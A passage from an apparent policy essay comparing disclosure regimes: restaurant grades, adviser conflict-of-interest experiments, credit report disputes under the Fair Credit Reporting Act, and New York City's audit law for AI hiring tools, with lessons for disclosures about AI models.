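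*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) re-examined this result. It found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit southern California just before grading began. Illness then fell in neighbouring counties too, which had not changed their grading. The grades may have affected where people ate, but there is no longer good evidence that they prevented hospital admissions.

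Grades can also become uninformative. In *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), Ho reported that nearly every restaurant in San Diego had an A. In New York, a restaurant's score at one inspection was a poor predictor of its score at the next, and the city had shifted inspectors' time towards settling disputes that restaurant owners brought over their grades. An owner knows the kitchen, has money at stake and can appeal to a tribunal, whereas a diner who suspects that an A is too generous can neither check the grade nor appeal it.

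### How disclosure can backfire

Sometimes disclosure leaves people worse off. For *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked 147 students to play estimators or advisers. Estimators saw a jar of coins briefly from a distance and earned money for accurately guessing the coins' value. Advisers, who could examine the jar closely, suggested a value to the estimators.

Some advisers earned more when the estimator guessed accurately. Others earned more when the estimator guessed high, which gave them a conflict of interest. Half of the estimators whose advisers had this conflict learned about it.

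| How the adviser earned money | Average advice | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| From an accurate estimate | About $16 | About $14 |
| From a high estimate, undisclosed | About $20 | About $17 |
| From a high estimate, disclosed | About $24 | About $18 |

Disclosing the conflict made the advice about $4 higher. Estimators who knew of the conflict were more sceptical, but they lowered the advice by only about $3 more than those who didn't. As a result, their estimates were less accurate and they earned less, while their advisers earned more.

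The researchers suggest two reasons why advisers exaggerated. An adviser who expects scepticism may inflate the figure to make up for it. Advisers may also feel that a warning makes exaggeration fair. The experiment involved small sums and strangers who would not meet again, so a professional adviser with a reputation to protect might exaggerate less.

*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), a later set of experiments by the same researchers, found that people discounted biased advice more successfully when they saw it next to unbiased advice. The comparison shows how large the bias is, which people can't tell just from knowing that an adviser is biased.

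A developer that lists its model's limitations could feel similarly free to sell the model for risky uses, as some of Kawakami and colleagues' interviewees feared. Nobody seems to have tested this. The remedy is easier to apply to AI models, because a reader can compare an independent test result with the developer's own.

### A disclosure built for challenge

The Fair Credit Reporting Act, a US law from 1970, links disclosure to a procedure for correcting errors. Maneesha Mithal, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection agency, explained in Senate testimony that the first step is the letter refusing an applicant a loan, which offers a free credit report and the chance to dispute errors in it.

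She then tells the bureau which entry is wrong. The bureau must send her dispute and all relevant information to the furnisher, the bank or debt collector that supplied the entry. The bureau must also reinvestigate, usually within 30 days, and tell her the result. If nobody can verify the entry, the bureau must delete it.

This procedure avoids most of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's objections. The notice arrives when she has a reason to read it. She can understand the file because it describes her own accounts, and she can check it against her bank statements. She does not have to prove the error conclusively, because an entry that nobody can support must be removed.

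An FTC study completed in 2012 measured how often people find errors when they check their credit reports. It had 1,001 people, selected to resemble the general public, review 2,968 reports with a trained helper. The researchers encouraged anyone who found a possible error that might affect their credit standing to dispute it, then compared the reports from before and after the disputes.

| Result | People | Share of participants |
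|---|---|---|
| Found a possible serious error and disputed it | 262 | 26% |
| Got at least one report changed | 206 | 21% |
| Had an error that changed their credit score | 129 | 13% |
| Moved to a better credit risk category | About 50 | 5% |

Among people who disputed their credit reports, 79% got a change. Most changes had little effect on credit scores. According to the FTC, only one person in 250 saw their score move by more than 100 points.

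The study counted every changed entry as a confirmed error. This probably overstates the number of errors, because bureaus also delete accurate entries that nobody verifies in time. The study may also have missed real errors that furnishers, the companies that supply data to the bureaus, wrongly defended. PERC (2017), a research group that had done its own study of credit reports, noted that the response rate was only 3.9%, so the participants may have been unusual. They also had a trained helper. The study is good evidence that people without technical training can find errors in their own records with some help, but weaker evidence about how many would do so alone.

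The FTC later questioned 121 participants with unresolved disputes. Of these, 37 now accepted the disputed information as correct. The other 84 still thought at least some of it was wrong, but half of them planned to give up their disputes.

### What happens to a dispute now

A duty to investigate disputes helps people only if the investigations are done properly. In January 2025 the CFPB penalised Equifax, one of the three big credit bureaus, for mishandling disputes. Equifax agreed to pay $15 million and change its procedures, without admitting or denying the findings. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025) describes what happened to a typical dispute.

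Suppose the loan applicant disputes a missed payment online and attaches a letter from her card company. She has to pick a reason from a short menu with fewer than a quarter of the reasons Equifax's staff can use. Equifax sends the furnisher her letter and a form with one or two numeric codes and perhaps a few words of text. The furnisher replies with a two-digit code indicating whether the entry is accurate or needs changing. In the vast majority of disputes, Equifax accepted this reply without review, even if the customer's documents contradicted it.

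Equifax staff did not look at most documents people submitted online, which broke the company's own policy. Equifax also rejected reliable documents for lacking details such as a full account number, but it did not publish its criteria. If someone disputed the same entry more than twice in 90 days without new information, Equifax presumed the later disputes were frivolous.

She would have received everything the law entitles her to: a notice, her file, a chance to dispute it and a result. But perhaps nobody at the bureau would have considered whether she was right.

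Equifax handled about 765,000 disputes a month, or more than nine million a year. Stewart assumed fewer than that for the whole country when he estimated that query access to models would be cheap. His estimate also looks less reassuring because disputes can be cheap partly because nobody investigates them. In 2021 TransUnion, another large credit bureau, had 171 workers responding to disputes about 38 million items. Handling every item by hand would have meant nearly 900 a day for each worker. TransUnion says it has since hired more staff.

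ProPublica (2026), a nonprofit news organisation, analysed complaints that people sent to the CFPB, which forwards them to the credit bureaus. Experian resolved nearly 20% in the customer's favour in 2024 but less than 1% in 2025. TransUnion's rate had roughly halved by October 2025. In 2025 the Trump administration stopped most of the CFPB's work and tried to dismiss most of its staff. Equifax, which had signed its agreement days before the change of government, showed no similar decline.

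The bureaus blame credit-repair firms, which charge people to dispute negative entries, even accurate ones. This is plausible, because a rise in bad complaints would lower the success rate even if the bureaus treated good ones just as well. Complaints to the CFPB about all companies rose from 3.2 million in 2024 to 6.6 million in 2025, according to *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse* (Berry, 2026). But bad complaints would not easily explain why Equifax's success rate did not fall as much, so weaker enforcement probably accounts for part of the decline.

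Success rates also varied widely in earlier years, although people had the right to dispute a credit report entry throughout. The ABA Banking Journal (2022) reported that the three credit bureaus offered relief on 25% of complaints in 2019 and on less than 2% in 2021. The rate recovered after the CFPB criticised their investigations in 2022.

These rates are not comparable with the 79% in the FTC study. People often complain to the CFPB after a direct dispute has failed, and the bureaus do not publish how direct disputes end.

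Even strong evidence can fail to get an error corrected. Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, found her ex-husband's $240,000 student loan on her credit report. The loan's account manager confirmed in writing that she did not owe it. She disputed the debt repeatedly, and TransUnion replied to her latest letter by postcard, saying it did not believe she had sent the letter. In January 2026 she sued all three credit bureaus.

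Kwami Abdul-Bey, a veteran in Arkansas, had almost the same problem as the loan applicant. The credit bureaus had wrongly deleted the record of a mortgage he had paid for ten years, and lenders told him his credit history was too short. The bureaus refused to restore the record, but his mortgage company promised to investigate after ProPublica contacted it.

Courts have also narrowed the duty to investigate. According to the National Consumer Law Center (2026), an advocacy group, some judges excuse a credit bureau if it can describe a dispute as "legal" or if the error is not "objective and verifiable". Someone who says "this debt is not mine" may therefore lose because who owes the debt is a legal question.

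Such patterns are also becoming harder for outsiders to see. In 2026 the CFPB added notices warning people that bureaus might ignore their complaints if they had not first disputed the error directly. ProPublica's *Dispatches* (2026) reported that by September the CFPB had decided to stop publishing complaints in consumers' own words.

### New York's law on hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, also relies on disclosure, but its disclosures are much harder to use in a challenge. An employer that uses certain automated tools to select staff must have an independent auditor test them for bias every year, post a summary of the results, and tell applicants that it uses them.

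The audit reports an impact ratio for each group defined by sex and race. If a tool advances 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 35 divided by 50, or 0.70. Under a common rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.80 suggests possible discrimination and justifies a closer look.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched 391 employers' websites as if they were looking for work, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The students and researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had posted both. Some reports were in website footers or among privacy notices and diversity statements, and none explained the figures well enough to help an applicant make a decision.

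The other employers may not have broken the law, because each employer largely decides whether the law applies to it. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If an employer said that a tool's ranking counts for 30% of its decision and two other factors count for 35% each, the law would not apply. Another employer that used the same software but gave it more weight than any other factor would have to publish an audit.

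Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. An applicant who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer uses no such tool, considers its tool exempt, or is hiding a bad result. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether the employer has complied.

The published results also look suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.80. Yet auditors in a related study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit but not published it. One employer had removed a report with two ratios below 0.80 before the study began.

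Employers have a reason to hide poor results. Local Law 144 does not forbid a biased tool, but published results could help someone sue under other discrimination laws. The fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a lawsuit could cost far more.

Enforcement depended on complaints. The city had received none by September 2024, more than a year after the law took effect, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Gerchick et al. (2025) had found only 44 audit reports by November 2024.

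In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. When the auditors called the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% of their test calls never reached the responsible department. That department had reviewed 32 posted audits and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff identified at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. Reviewing posted audits also cannot catch an employer that posts nothing. The department has agreed to most of the recommendations, including better handling of complaints.

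The applicant's main difficulty is that she usually does not know whether a tool rejected her, and the audit contains nothing about her own application. Better phone lines would not solve this. If she thinks the employer has wrongly exempted itself, the law gives her no way to challenge that or to sue. She can ask for another form of assessment, but the employer need not offer one unless another law requires it.

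The law may have done some good without anyone bringing a challenge. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. That could reduce algorithmic bias, but nobody knows whether the people who replaced the tools are fairer.

### What makes people challenge

Credit reports and the disclosures required by New York City's Local Law 144 both give information about systems that score people. One credit bureau receives hundreds of thousands of disputes a month, while the city received no complaints in more than a year. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because credit bureaus hold files on most American adults and credit-repair firms inflate the number of disputes. But the two kinds of disclosure also differ in ways that would affect whether people are willing and able to object.

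| Feature | Credit reports | Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|
| When people hear of it | When a lender refuses them | While looking for a job, if at all |
| What they can check | Entries about themselves | Average results for groups |
| Who decides whether the duty applies | The law, whenever a report contributes to a refusal | In practice, the employer |
| Who must answer an objection | The bureau, usually within 30 days | Nobody, though the city may investigate |
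| What happens if nobody can justify the result | The bureau must delete the entry | Nothing |
| Who can punish a breach | Regulators, and the affected person through the courts | The city |

Comparing two laws cannot show which of these differences matters most. The timing, the personal record and the clear address for objections probably lead people to start a challenge. Whether the challenge succeeds depends more on the duty to answer and on who enforces that duty. Experian's customers had the same right to dispute their files in 2025 as in 2024, but far fewer of their complaints succeeded.

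A disclosure about a model could easily include the features that prompt people to challenge a decision. A bank could send each refused applicant the data recorded about her and name a person who must reply by a set deadline. Article 86 of the EU AI Act provides only part of this, because it sets no deadline for the answer.

The rule that a credit bureau must delete information nobody can verify is harder to apply to a bank's lending model. A bank can delete a disputed debt from its records, but it still has to decide whether to lend. The nearest equivalent would be to rerun the model without the disputed entry, or to have a loan officer make a new decision if the bank cannot justify the score. Either rule would give the bank a reason to respond to objections, because at present the refusal stands if it ignores them.
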